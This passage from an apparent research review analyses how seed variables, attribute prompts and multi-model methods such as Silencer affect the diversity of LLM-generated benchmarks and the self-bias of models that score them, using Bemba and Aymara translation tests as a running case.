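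| Seed variable | Chat (Pombal and colleagues) | Translation (Pombal and colleagues) | Translation (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and subtopic | 569 pairs | 569 pairs | 569 pairs |
| Style | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Length | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Difficulty | 5 | – | – |
| Writer | 12 | – | – |
| Writing proficiency | 4 | – | – |
| Combinations | 9,832,320 | 40,968 | 20,484 |

Pombal and colleagues report the total for chat. The other two totals follow from the same lists, assuming Xu and colleagues kept all the subtopics.

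These totals overstate how varied the tests are. Similar values, such as the styles "concise" and "minimalist", count as much as very different ones, such as the subtopics quantum computing and haiku. A test also uses only a few hundred of the possible combinations.

Random draws don't cover a list evenly either. If the program draws uniformly from T topics, the expected number of different topics among n passages is

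T × (1 − (1 − 1/T)^n)

With 81 topics and 200 passages, about 74 topics would appear and about seven would be missing. By the same reasoning, the passages would cover about 169 different combinations of topic and subtopic. The other 31 or so passages would repeat one of these combinations, though usually in another style or length. On average, about one pair of passages would come from exactly the same prompt.

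The 500 source texts that Pombal and colleagues generated for each language pair covered topics and subtopics unevenly. Mumbai was the topic of 12 texts and Spain of only two. "Cultural heritage" is a subtopic of at least ten topics, so it appeared 16 times, while "vaccination programs" appeared in neither the translation test nor the chat test. A program could avoid most of this unevenness by shuffling the 81 topics and using each one before repeating any. Each topic would then appear two or three times in a test of 200 passages.

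At temperature 0, the seed values are the only deliberate source of variation. If changing "concise" to "minimalist" hardly affects the model's most probable wording, the two prompts will produce nearly the same passage.

### Plain and attributed prompts

Researchers used randomly drawn attributes to generate training data before they used them to generate tests. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), Yu, Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write texts for training classifiers that sort texts by topic. The texts imitated four real collections: New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and technical questions from StackExchange.

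The plain prompt for news specified only the topic, such as the federal budget. The attributed prompt, AttrPrompt, added a subtopic, a length in words, a writing style and a continent. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and the researchers selected the best ones by hand.

The table compares the results on three measures. Vocabulary is the number of different words in the whole collection. The other two columns give the average similarity in meaning between pairs of texts, first for pairs on the same topic and then for all pairs. Each cell gives the figure for the plain prompt, then the attributed prompt, then the real texts in brackets.

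| Collection | Vocabulary (thousands) | Similarity within a topic | Similarity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 20.6 → 21.4 (70.8) | 0.568 → 0.474 (0.358) | 0.135 → 0.182 (0.122) |
| Amazon | 11.6 → 14.0 (44.7) | 0.620 → 0.483 (0.251) | 0.241 → 0.246 (0.114) |
| Reddit | 19.9 → 25.4 (50.8) | 0.818 → 0.474 (0.261) | 0.201 → 0.122 (0.054) |
| StackExchange | 13.3 → 17.8 (52.3) | 0.804 → 0.375 (0.196) | 0.302 → 0.114 (0.063) |

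Texts on the same topic became much less alike in all four collections. The effect on vocabulary was smaller, with gains of 4 to 34 percent. Even the texts generated with attributes used at most half as many different words as the real ones. Attributes seem to change what ChatGPT writes about more than the words it uses.

Overall similarity fell sharply for Reddit and StackExchange, but it rose for the New York Times and slightly for Amazon. In the New York Times data, the average similarity between texts on different topics rose from 0.101 to 0.159. One likely reason is that the same few styles and continents recurred under every topic. For example, an article about tennis and one about the budget could both be set in Asia, a shared feature that plain prompts would not have given them.

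This comparison probably understates the effect of seed variables in a translation test. The plain prompts already included a topic, so the figures measure only what the additional attributes contributed. In the Bemba test, the topic is a seed variable, and the equivalent plain prompt would be just a request for a Bemba text.

The news articles that ChatGPT wrote from plain prompts were also geographically unbalanced. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to estimate where each article took place, and it assigned 68 percent of them to North America and 0.7 percent to Africa. Real New York Times articles were also mostly about North America, so some of this imbalance was realistic. The attributed prompts spread the articles more evenly across the continents, which made their locations more varied but less like those in the newspaper.

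Classifiers trained on the attributed texts were 5.8 to 9.9 percentage points more accurate on real texts than those trained on the plain ones. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a time, for instance by giving every review the same style, accuracy usually fell. When they fixed every attribute at the value that had worked best individually, the classifier did significantly worse than with random values. Raising the temperature of the plain prompt did not significantly help.

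Better training data doesn't necessarily make a better test. A classifier can benefit from unusual examples even if the training data contains far too many of them, because it only has to learn the difference between topics. A test score is an average over the items, so including too many unusual ones changes the score.

### Whether seeded tests rank models correctly

Pombal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that seed variables can improve a test. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate chat questions in English, Chinese, French and Korean, and source texts for 11 pairs of languages. They then checked how well the resulting rankings agreed with human ones, using this measure:

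pairwise accuracy = pairs of models in the same order in both rankings ÷ all pairs of models

Two identical rankings have a pairwise accuracy of 100 percent, and a random order scores 50 percent on average. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

For English chat, the human ranking came from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how many of the 231 model pairs each test ranked in the same order as the Arena.

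| Test | Pairs in the human order | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curated Arena questions | 209 | 90.5% |
| Five standard tests, average rank | 205 | 88.7% |
| Generated questions | 198 | 85.7% |
| Best single standard test | 196 | 84.8% |
| Five standard tests, average score | 191 | 82.7% |

The generated questions did better than the usual method of averaging scores on standard tests, but worse than averaging each model's ranks on the same tests. In French, they even did better than the translated curated questions, though by only one pair out of 66.

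For translation, the human ranking came from WMT24, an annual competition in which professional translators assess the entries. The generated test put 113 of 143 pairs (79 percent) in the human order. Four automatic metrics got between 116 and 119 right, but they had the advantage of scoring the same texts as the human judges. None of the 11 language pairs included a language as poorly covered as Bemba.

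Pombal and colleagues also varied the number of attributes in the English chat prompt. Adding attributes raised pairwise accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, or about 14 of the 231 pairs. Asking the generator for a reference answer made only a marginal difference, and so did having the evaluator compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

The number of questions mattered less than the number of attributes. Accuracy rose substantially over the first 100 questions, but going from 100 to 500 added only about 2.5 points. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the variety of the questions matters more than their number, which is plausible because new questions that resemble the old ones add little information. But accuracy would also level off if the remaining errors came from the evaluator or from the difficulty of ranking models that were almost equally good. A hundred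 questions may be enough to rank 22 chat models roughly but too few to detect a small advantage for one of them.

It is also unclear whether the gain from extra attributes came from less repetition. The chat attributes include difficulty, with five levels from "easy" to "arguably impossible to answer". Harder questions can separate good models from average ones even if the wording is repetitive. To find the cause, researchers could add one attribute at a time and measure how similar the questions are in each version.

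Higher pairwise accuracy is not evidence of lower self-bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the English questions and scored the answers but was not one of the 22 models tested, so the ranking could not show whether the test favoured Claude. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the models that wrote the tests also took them, and self-bias remained despite the seed variables.

Seed variables also can't make up for a generator that writes a language badly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the Korean questions, pairwise accuracy was between 31 and 65 percent, depending on the evaluator. When Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, wrote them, it was between 73 and 88 percent. If a 70-billion-parameter model can fail this badly in Korean, a good list of topics is unlikely to guarantee a good test in Bemba or Aymara.

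### Where seeding fails

A model may ignore some of the seed values. The Bemba meta-prompt lists a style for each passage, but the main instruction mentions only the topic, subtopic and length. If the model ignores the style, the number of effective combinations falls from 20,484 to 1,138. In a test of 200 passages, about 17 pairs would then share effectively the same prompt.

Researchers could check whether the style variable is working by asking a reader who hasn't seen the prompts to identify the style of each passage. If the reader does no better than chance, it isn't working. Length is easier to check when the prompt gives a word count, as Yu and colleagues did with ranges such as 30 to 80 words, than when it uses terms like "short" and "medium", which leave the length up to the model.

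In English, at least, models can follow unusual combinations of seed values. One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chat questions begins "omg omg can u tell me" and asks for a free place in Sydney with candy, games and roller coasters at 3 a.m. The seed values probably included a child as the writer and low writing proficiency. A model with a limited command of Bemba may not know enough ways of writing in it to produce this kind of contrast.

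Even when the model follows the topic, it may write about every topic in the same way, as the similarity scores for the Bemba and Aymara passages suggest. In Gemini's looping passage about mobile phones, the seed values affected only the first few lines.

The problem also occurs in English. *METASYNTH* (Riaz, Bhabesh et al., 2025) argues that filling the slots of a fixed template produces limited diversity, and it includes AttrPrompt in this criticism. It reports that many financial texts generated from similar prompts open with phrases such as "In today's ever-changing financial landscape". Its experiments don't test the criticism of AttrPrompt directly, because the comparison template varied the example documents rather than attributes such as style and topic.

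Some seed values don't fit together. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt that combines the Affordable Care Act, the role of state governments and Oceania. ChatGPT responded with an article about New Zealand's state governments implementing the Act, although it is an American law and New Zealand has no state governments. Xu and colleagues' translation lists allow a medium-length haiku in an academic style, and the chat lists allow a child who writes like a virtuoso.

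A false statement can still be a fair test of translation, since the translator only has to convey what the passage says. But a nonsensical passage makes errors harder to identify. If a model translates "state governments" as "local authorities", the evaluator has to decide whether this is a mistake or a sensible reading of a confused text. Clashing seed values are a bigger problem in a test of factual questions, where an impossible premise can leave a question with no correct answer.

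Removing bad combinations is simple if the researchers can list them in advance. With millions of combinations they can't, so they would have to check the finished texts or let the choice of one value depend on the others.

The lists also determine the mix of subjects. Drawing topics uniformly gives patents as much weight as public health, a balance few users would choose. About 62 of the 200 Bemba passages would be about one of the 25 places on the list. None of these places is in Africa, and none is a country where most Bemba or Aymara speakers live. The list includes both Portugal and Lisbon, perhaps because Pombal and colleagues mostly work in Portugal.

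A Bemba test built from these lists would cover Stockholm and Dubai far more than Zambian towns, farming or local government. It would also include subtopics such as edge computing and 5G networks, for which Bemba writers may use the English terms. These borrowed terms could make a passage easier to translate into English without showing much about how well the model knows Bemba.

Researchers can correct the mix by listing values that suit the intended use and weighting them accordingly. A clinic might want 40 percent of the passages to be about symptoms and medicines, and none about stock exchanges. This test would cover fewer subjects than one built from the 81 general topics, but it would represent the clinic's needs better.

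### Personas, random strings and keywords

A program can also randomize things other than topics and styles. Geng and colleagues compared several alternatives in October 2026. In one, the model answers as a randomly chosen persona. In another, it receives a string of random characters and must let it influence the response.

In Gacha Decoding, the model plans its response as a series of decisions. For a story, the first decision might be the setting. The model lists possible settings, and a random number generator picks one. For the next decision, the model lists options that fit this setting, and so on until the plan is complete.

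Geng and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different responses in a set and equals 1 if all are identical. They counted only responses that reached at least 95 percent of the average quality of ordinary responses to the same request. The table gives the scores for 256 responses per request.

| Method | Chat, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chat, GPT-5.5 | Stories, Claude Opus 4.8 | Stories, GPT-5.5 |
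|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.84 | 1.94 | 5.53 | 5.27 |
| Random string | 2.89 | 2.05 | 6.14 | 5.14 |
| Persona | 5.54 | 3.22 | 8.37 | 6.73 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 9.87 | 11.84 | 11.10 |

Random strings helped Claude a little and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. Personas worked better, probably because a persona suggests subjects and opinions, while a random string has no obvious meaning. For a Bemba test, a persona such as a market trader in Kasama, in northern Zambia, might also add local details missing from the 81 topics. Geng and colleagues didn't test this, since their experiments covered chat, fiction, images and protein design rather than benchmarks in low-resource languages.

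The same study also tested three open models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word. Personas lost at most 10 percent of their diversity, because the variation came from outside the model. A method in which the model lists several answers at once lost 38 to 52 percent on chat and almost all its diversity on stories. External seed values are therefore a sensible choice for a test generated at temperature 0, such as the Bemba one.

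Geng and colleagues also tested whether each choice should depend on the earlier ones. With Claude Opus 4.8, making the choices independently reduced the Vendi score from 10.61 to 7.96 on chat and from 10.08 to 8.40 on stories, based on 128 responses. The standard method of seeding draws style and length independently of the topic, so it probably loses some variety in the same way. Dependent choices should also produce fewer clashes, because a story's setting, such as New Zealand, is already in the model's context when it lists the political institutions involved.

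When Claude chose from its own list instead of leaving the choice to a random number generator, the chat score fell to 5.34, because Claude tended to pick options near the middle.

Gacha Decoding has two disadvantages for a benchmark. With it, about a fifth of Claude's chat responses fell below the quality threshold, compared with 5 percent under ordinary sampling, so researchers would have to discard more items. The model also writes the options, which could fill the test with subjects it knows well. If people write a fixed list instead, the model no longer chooses the topics, though it still chooses the details.

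Seed values can come from real material instead of a list. To test models that interpret images, Pombal and colleagues asked Claude to write each question about a randomly drawn photograph, with no list of attributes. The test ranked 56 of 66 pairs of models in the same order as humans did, compared with 54 for a combination of eight standard tests.

Riaz and colleagues compared keywords made up by a model with keywords from real web pages as starting points for documents about finance and biomedicine. Both versions used the same system, in which one model directs several others and rejects documents that resemble earlier ones. The table shows the change in diversity relative to the fixed template with example documents. "Wording" is the variety of word sequences, and "meaning" is the average semantic distance between documents.

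| Source of texts | Finance, wording | Finance, meaning | Biomedicine, wording | Biomedicine, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented keywords | +27% | +12% | +33% | −1% |
| Keywords from real pages | +46% | +4% | +37% | +4% |
| Real web pages themselves | +74% | +55% | +65% | +36% |

Keywords from real pages led to more varied wording in both fields, but more varied meaning only in biomedicine. Length is unlikely to explain the differences, because all the generated documents were at most 400 words long and the real pages were of similar length. Much of the gain over the template may come from the system's repeated checking rather than the keywords, since the template version had no separate models to compare documents and request changes.

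With the checking, a document took about 3.6 minutes on a single processing thread, compared with a few seconds for a template. At that rate, 200 documents would take 12 hours, which is manageable for a benchmark. Even with the checking, cryptocurrency and a few other fashionable subjects kept recurring in the financial documents.

Using real material would be harder in Bemba, which has much less text online than English. But the keywords don't have to be in the language of the test. Researchers could take them from Zambian newspapers, most of which publish in English, and have the model write the passages in Bemba.

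## Whether more diverse inputs lower self-favouring scores

Xu and colleagues used seed variables for every passage in the Bemba study, and self-bias still appeared. The study does not show whether, or by how much, the seeds reduced it, because there was no control set of passages generated by the same models without seeds.

The tests that Yuan and colleagues generated with BenchMaker leave the same question open. In this method, the model lists attributes relevant to the task, and randomly drawn values of these attributes guide each question. Yuan and colleagues therefore also found self-bias despite a form of seeding.

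Xu and colleagues tested something narrower: whether a varied selection of seeded passages produces less self-bias than a repetitive one.

### Selecting the less repetitive passages

The experiment covered Bemba and Aymara, with English as the target language, and reused the 200 passages per model.

1. For each passage, the researchers calculated a chrF@5 score against the same model's other passages.
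2. They formed three subsets of 50 passages: the most similar, a random selection and the least similar.
3. They calculated each model's self-bias on each subset and averaged the two languages.

The table gives the results for both settings. More negative figures mean more self-bias.

| Setting | Passages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-only | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
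| Generator-only | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Generator-only | Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Full-benchmark | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Full-benchmark | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Full-benchmark | Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

In the generator-only setting, all three models had the most self-bias on the most similar passages and the least on the least similar ones. (Claude's +0.045 means it did slightly worse on its own passages than on its rivals'.) The same was true of Gemini and Claude in the full-benchmark setting, but GPT-4.1's self-bias hardly changed.

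The first version of the study based its case for diversity on the full-benchmark figures. The revised version puts the generator-only figures in the main text and the full-benchmark figures in an appendix, where Xu and colleagues say that the effect of selection on a full benchmark depends on the model.

### The gain over a random selection

Comparing the most similar passages with the least similar ones exaggerates the benefit, because nobody would deliberately build a test from the most repetitive passages. A user would instead choose between a random subset and the least similar passages. The table shows how much self-bias increases when the user switches from the random subset to the least similar passages.

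| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-only | 0.037 (18% less) | 0.045 (19% less) | 0.098 (past zero) |
| Full-benchmark | 0.092 (27% less) | −0.009 (no gain) | 0.016 (3% less) |

Xu and colleagues call Claude's generator-only reduction modest, although it is the largest of the three in absolute terms. Claude's self-bias in this setting was small to begin with, and the reduction took it past zero to a negative value almost as large.

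Keeping the 50 least similar passages also means throwing away 150. A user could discard only the 50 most similar instead. Because self-bias is a difference between averages, the published figures allow an estimate for the remaining 150 passages, if the random subset is representative of all 200:

self-bias without the most similar quarter = (4 × random − most similar) / 3

In the full-benchmark setting, this gives −0.323 for Gemini, −0.248 for GPT-4.1 and −0.593 for Claude. The GPT-4.1 and Claude figures are as good as those for the 50 least similar passages, and the test would be three times as large, but Gemini would lose most of its gain.

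### How certain the differences are

With only 50 passages per language, chance could produce fairly large differences between subsets. Xu and colleagues report that full-benchmark self-bias was significantly lower on the least similar passages than on the most similar ones for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-4.1.

The researchers' resampling of the 200 Bemba passages allows a rough check of the reported significance. If ranks vary as much in Aymara as in Bemba, and the researchers filtered all three models' tests, the 95 percent margin of error for each full-benchmark figure is about 0.10 for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for Claude. For the difference between two subsets, the margin rises to about 0.15 for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and 0.20 for Claude. Gemini's difference of 0.150 is about equal to its margin. Claude's difference of 0.085 is well within its margin, so Claude's result is weaker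 evidence than the reported significance suggests.

The generator-only differences are probably even less certain, because MetricX-QE's scores rarely tie and the ranks therefore vary more from passage to passage. With no ties and three equally good translators, the margin for a difference between subsets would be about 0.28. Even Claude's change of 0.250 is smaller than that, and the gains over a random selection are smaller still.

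The consistent direction of the results is evidence of a real effect. If the order of the three subsets were random and independent for each model, the chance of all three models following the predicted order would be 1 in 216. The true chance is probably higher, because each model's self-bias depends partly on its rank on the other models' passages, so the three results aren't independent.

### Typical passages and unusual ones

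Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as interventional evidence because they changed the diversity of the test and observed the effect on self-bias. This is stronger evidence than observing that repetitive models tend to be biased. It is also relevant in practice, since a user who filters passages in the same way makes the same change. Test size can't explain the differences between the three subsets, because each of them, including the random one, has 50 passages.

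But the researchers did not change any of the passages. Models translate each passage without seeing the rest of the test, so removing a passage's near-copies can't affect how well a model translates it. The experiment therefore compares a model's typical passages with its unusual ones. The two groups may differ in more than their wording, so diversity may not be the cause of any difference in their self-favouring scores.

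The most and least similar subsets probably differ in length. Long passages tend to get higher chrF scores against their neighbours, so the most similar subset may contain mostly "medium" passages and the least similar subset mostly "short" ones. Short passages give the translators fewer chances to make mistakes, so more translations get the same mark, and self-bias measured from ranks can shrink even if the wording is no more varied. This would mainly affect the full-benchmark results, where ties are common. Researchers could avoid it by selecting passages within each length, or by adjusting for length statistically, as in *DevBench*.

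Looping passages could distort the results in either direction. If several of Gemini's passages get stuck on the same word, they closely resemble one another and end up in the most similar subset. Leaving out that subset would remove broken text rather than a repetitive style. A passage that loops on a word the other passages rarely use has few close matches, so it would end up in the least similar subset. Gemini wrote 52 looping passages in Aymara, enough to fill the least similar subset. All three models usually reproduced the loops in their translations, and an evaluator may give three broken translations the same low mark. These ties would reduce the measured self-bias without making the test fairer.

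Claude's own passages contained no loops, so loops there can't explain its results. This supports the paper's interpretation, since Claude had the largest generator-only change. But Claude's self-bias also depends on how it ranks on Gemini's and GPT-4.1's passages. If the researchers filtered all three tests at once, loops in Gemini's subset could have affected Claude's figure.

Unusual passages may also be harder, perhaps because they contain rarer words. Harder passages could make the differences between models clearer or make all the models do equally badly, so the effect on self-bias is hard to predict. Reporting the average translation score, average length and number of loops for each subset would show which of these explanations are plausible.

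Researchers could also rank passages by how much more they resemble other texts by the model that wrote them than texts by rival models, instead of using chrF@5 alone. If, as proposed, habits specific to one model cause the self-bias, selecting passages this way should reduce it more than using chrF@5 alone.

### Comparing the three models

If repetition causes self-bias, models that repeat themselves more should favour themselves more. The table compares three signs of repetition with self-bias on the random subsets. "Similarity" is the within-model chrF@5 score, averaged over Bemba and Aymara. "Margin" is how much closer a model's passages are to its own set than to the other two sets.

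| Model | Looping passages | Similarity | Margin | Generator-only self-bias | Full-benchmark self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.3% | 36.8 | 4.4 | −0.207 | −0.342 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 39.3 | 6.8 | −0.240 | −0.256 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 40.5 | 3.2 | −0.053 | −0.616 |

The number of loops doesn't predict generator-only self-bias well, since GPT-4.1 had far fewer loops than Gemini but slightly more self-bias. Similarity is a worse predictor, because it is highest for Claude, which had the least self-bias. Ranking the models by margin gives the same order as ranking them by self-bias, which fits the idea that only repetition specific to one model favours that model. But with three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

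English passages don't show the same pattern. Claude has the smallest margin there too, but it is the only model with negative generator-only self-bias, at −0.076. All three English figures are close to zero, so their order may not be meaningful.

None of the signs of repetition predicts self-bias on the full benchmark. Claude goes from the least self-bias to the most when it also scores the translations, as it did in the four-language averages.

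This may explain why selection reduced Claude's self-bias so little in the full benchmark. Switching from the most similar to the least similar passages changed Claude's generator-only self-bias by 0.250, but its full-benchmark self-bias by only 0.085. If most of the advantage comes from Claude's scoring, even perfectly varied passages would leave most of it in place.

### Evidence from newer models

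No one seems to have replicated the selection experiment, with either the original models or newer ones. Several 2026 studies examine newer models on varied generated tests, but they don't compare varied inputs with repetitive ones.

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter form of seeding. They set quotas for subject, question format, difficulty and the share of deliberately tricky questions. After each batch, a program checked which quotas were unmet and requested more questions of those kinds. This avoids the uneven coverage that random draws produce.

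For an English computer-science test, they compare each model family's score on its own questions with its score on other families' questions. Claude scored 9.1 percentage points lower on its own questions. Zheng and colleagues warn that such gaps can simply reflect how hard a family's questions are.

Their figures allow a rough correction for question difficulty. The second column below shows how much easier or harder each family's questions were for all the tested models, compared with the average of the other families' questions. The last column is the original gap minus this difference. All figures are in percentage points, and positive values in the last column suggest self-favouring.

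| Family | Gap on own questions | Ease of the questions | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

After the correction, seven of the eight families are within about one point of zero. The correction is imperfect because the figures for ease cover only questions that a program could mark. Still, a test with varied inputs can have very little self-bias. The quotas may not be the reason, since Zheng and colleagues did not generate a version without them. The test also did not include a low-resource language, and models did little of the scoring.

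The choice of generator also made little difference to the rankings in *DevBench*. Rankings based on problems from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had correlations of at least 0.91 with one another, so any favouritism could have changed the order only slightly.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) suggests that varied subjects may not be enough. The researchers used a commercial model to translate GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into Greek, and kept 250 human translations as a check. They then tested a model and three versions of it fine-tuned on text from the same commercial model family that produced the translations.

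| Model | Human translations | Machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6% | 90.7% | −4.9 |
| Subset version | 94.0% | 95.1% | +1.1 |
| Reasoning version | 93.6% | 95.3% | +1.7 |
| Two-phase version | 87.6% | 90.4% | +2.8 |

The original model scored best of the four on the human translations, but two of the fine-tuned versions overtook it on the machine translations. The researchers attribute this to register, since the fine-tuned versions had learned the commercial family's way of writing Greek and the original model had not. If one set had been harder than the other, all four scores would probably have moved in the same direction.

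People wrote the original problems, so the translating model had no control over their subjects, and its Greek phrasing alone seems to have changed the ranking. This doesn't directly measure self-bias, because the models with the advantage had learned from the translator's family and were not the translator itself. Still, it gives reason to doubt that random topics will remove an advantage that comes from a model's usual phrasing. Adding a style variable might help, if the model is proficient enough in the language to vary its style.

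### The experiment that is missing

To measure the effect of seeding, the same models would have to write passages with and without seed variables. Combining this with the selection experiment gives four conditions, two of which Xu and colleagues tested. The table shows the three models' average generator-only self-bias in those two conditions.

| Prompt | Random passages | Least similar passages |
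|---|---|---|
| Without seed variables | Not tested | Not tested |
| With seed variables | −0.167 | −0.107 |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of seeding, and comparing the columns would show the effect of selection. The seeds would add little if selection worked as well on unseeded passages as on seeded ones, but they would be necessary if selection failed on the unseeded passages because those were too similar to one another.

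Self-bias could be higher or lower in the missing figures. Unseeded passages would probably be more repetitive than even the most similar seeded ones, which suggests more self-bias. But a model that can choose any topic might write about familiar subjects in everyday words that other models handle equally well, which could lower self-bias.

The unseeded prompts would need a temperature above 0 to produce different passages. The seeded prompts should use the same temperature so that only the seeds differ. Zheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for writing questions and 0 for answering them, which is a workable precedent. The seeded and unseeded prompts should specify the same word count, and researchers should report results with and without looping passages.

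Further conditions could vary the number of seed variables. Pombal and colleagues have released the code for their experiment with attributes, and researchers could extend that experiment to self-bias by including the generators among the tested models.

Human rankings would provide a yardstick that doesn't change when the rivals' tests change. People who read both Bemba and English would rank the three models' translations of each model's passages, and of original passages by Bemba writers. Researchers could then split a model's self-bias into two parts:

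scoring part = evaluator's average rank for the model on its own passages − human average rank on the same passages

writing part = human average rank for the model on its own passages − human average rank on human-written passages

More varied inputs should mainly reduce the part of self-favouring that comes from writing the test inputs. If the part that comes from scoring stayed large, as Claude's results suggest it might, the remedy would have to involve the evaluator.

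A test can mix human-written and generated items, as *SemVerBench* does by taking a quarter of its questions from official software test suites. But for Bemba, someone would have to write original passages, because the FLORES-200 texts are translations.

The experiment would also need far more than 50 passages per subset. Selection improved generator-only self-bias by 0.060 on average. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 passages from each model in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small in the writing part, assuming few ties. They would need fewer to detect a large effect of seeding.

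## Drawing seeds and test items from several models

All three models in the Bemba study received the same list of topics and styles. In many generated benchmarks, the generator proposes its own list, which may reflect its preferences. Researchers can reduce any one model's influence by merging lists from several models, or by having several models write the questions as well.

### Lists proposed by one model

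*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* tested 16 models with openings that named no subject, such as "Let's break this down." The model families tended to write about different subjects. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming or mathematics 52 percent of the time, while Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9 percent. GPT-OSS's programming texts were also more advanced, with about 68 percent at advanced or expert level, compared with 28 percent of Llama's.

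A list of topics from GPT-OSS might therefore contain too much code and number theory, which would make a general test less representative. The test would favour GPT-OSS only if GPT-OSS were also unusually good at those subjects, and a model's most frequent subjects aren't necessarily its best. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, for example, but it may do no worse than the other models on legal benchmarks. The experiment also left out the usual chat format, so a model asked directly for exam topics may produce a more balanced list.

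### How Silencer works

Silencer, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, spreads the work of writing a benchmark over several models.

1. Each model proposes attributes and values for the task. Each then receives all the lists, removes unsuitable attributes, adds missing values, merges duplicates and returns at least eight attributes. Random draws from this merged list guide its questions.
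2. For every question, a program picks one of the models at random to reword it without changing the meaning or the correct answer.
3. All the models answer the question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final answer for the key.
4. The program combines the benchmarks, taking more questions from those that seem less biased.

The model that wrote a question still has considerable influence over it. It merges the lists for its own use and makes the final decision on the answer key. With seven models, it also rewords about one in seven of its own questions, because the model that does the rewording is chosen at random from all seven.

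The last step needs an estimate of each benchmark's bias, but researchers who generate a test often have no human-written one to compare it with. Silencer uses the combined benchmark as a substitute. Every benchmark starts with the same weight, and the program repeats three operations until the weights stop changing:

- It averages each model's performance over all the benchmarks, using the current weights.
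- It calculates the correlation between the models' results on each benchmark and these averages.
- It gives each benchmark a new weight based on its correlation.

The update rule is

new weight(i) = (max(0, correlation(i)) + ε) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all benchmarks

where ε is 0.000001 and prevents all the weights from being zero. Three benchmarks with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would supply 45, 40 and 15 percent of the questions. Yuan and colleagues also tried weights based on each model's estimated self-bias or its accuracy, but these tracked the true self-bias less well.

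The rule assumes that a benchmark that disagrees with the others is more biased, which may not be true. In the average ranks from the three Bemba tests, Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests put Claude last, while Claude's own test puts it first. With equal starting weights, the correlations are 0.77 for Gemini's test, 0.99 for GPT-4.1's and −0.79 for Claude's. The rule drops Claude's test in the first round, and the other two end up with about half the weight each. If Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests were both wrong about Claude, the rule would have discarded the only test that ranked it correctly.

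The final weights also depend on the starting weights. If Claude's test began with all the weight, it would keep nearly all of it. This example contradicts the Silencer paper's proof that the weights always reach the same final values.

### What each step contributed

Seven models generated the questions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. All seven also served as reference models, along with nine others. The questions covered mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, and each task had an established human-written benchmark for comparison. Yuan and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random draws of models, each with three to seven generators and at least eight reference models.

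Silencer was applied to two existing generation methods, which served as baselines. With AttrPrompt, the simpler of the two, self-bias before applying Silencer was 0.143 in mathematics, 0.115 in language understanding and 0.109 in commonsense reasoning.

BenchMaker, the main baseline, adds checks on variety, difficulty and accuracy. The table shows its self-bias with different parts of Silencer.

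| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| With merged attributes | 0.1179 | 0.0748 | 0.1059 |
| With rewording | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| With rechecked answers | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.1021 |
| With all three | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| All three, combined with equal weights | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
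| Full Silencer | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

Merging the attributes reduced self-bias by only 2 to 7 percent. In mathematics, it fell by 0.0026, about a tenth of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues had attributed to the choice of subject. One likely reason is that the content of each question still depends on the model that writes it, regardless of which model supplied the topic.

Rewording lowered self-bias in mathematics and language understanding but not in commonsense reasoning. Rechecking the answers helped most in the other two tasks, though in mathematics it helped less than rewording. Together, the three steps removed 15 to 36 percent of the self-bias.

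They also made the mathematics questions more varied, raising the number of different two-word sequences by 10 percent on average. Almost all of the increase came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-Plus. The number fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the most varied questions to begin with. Models that already write varied questions may therefore gain little from these steps.

### How much is dilution

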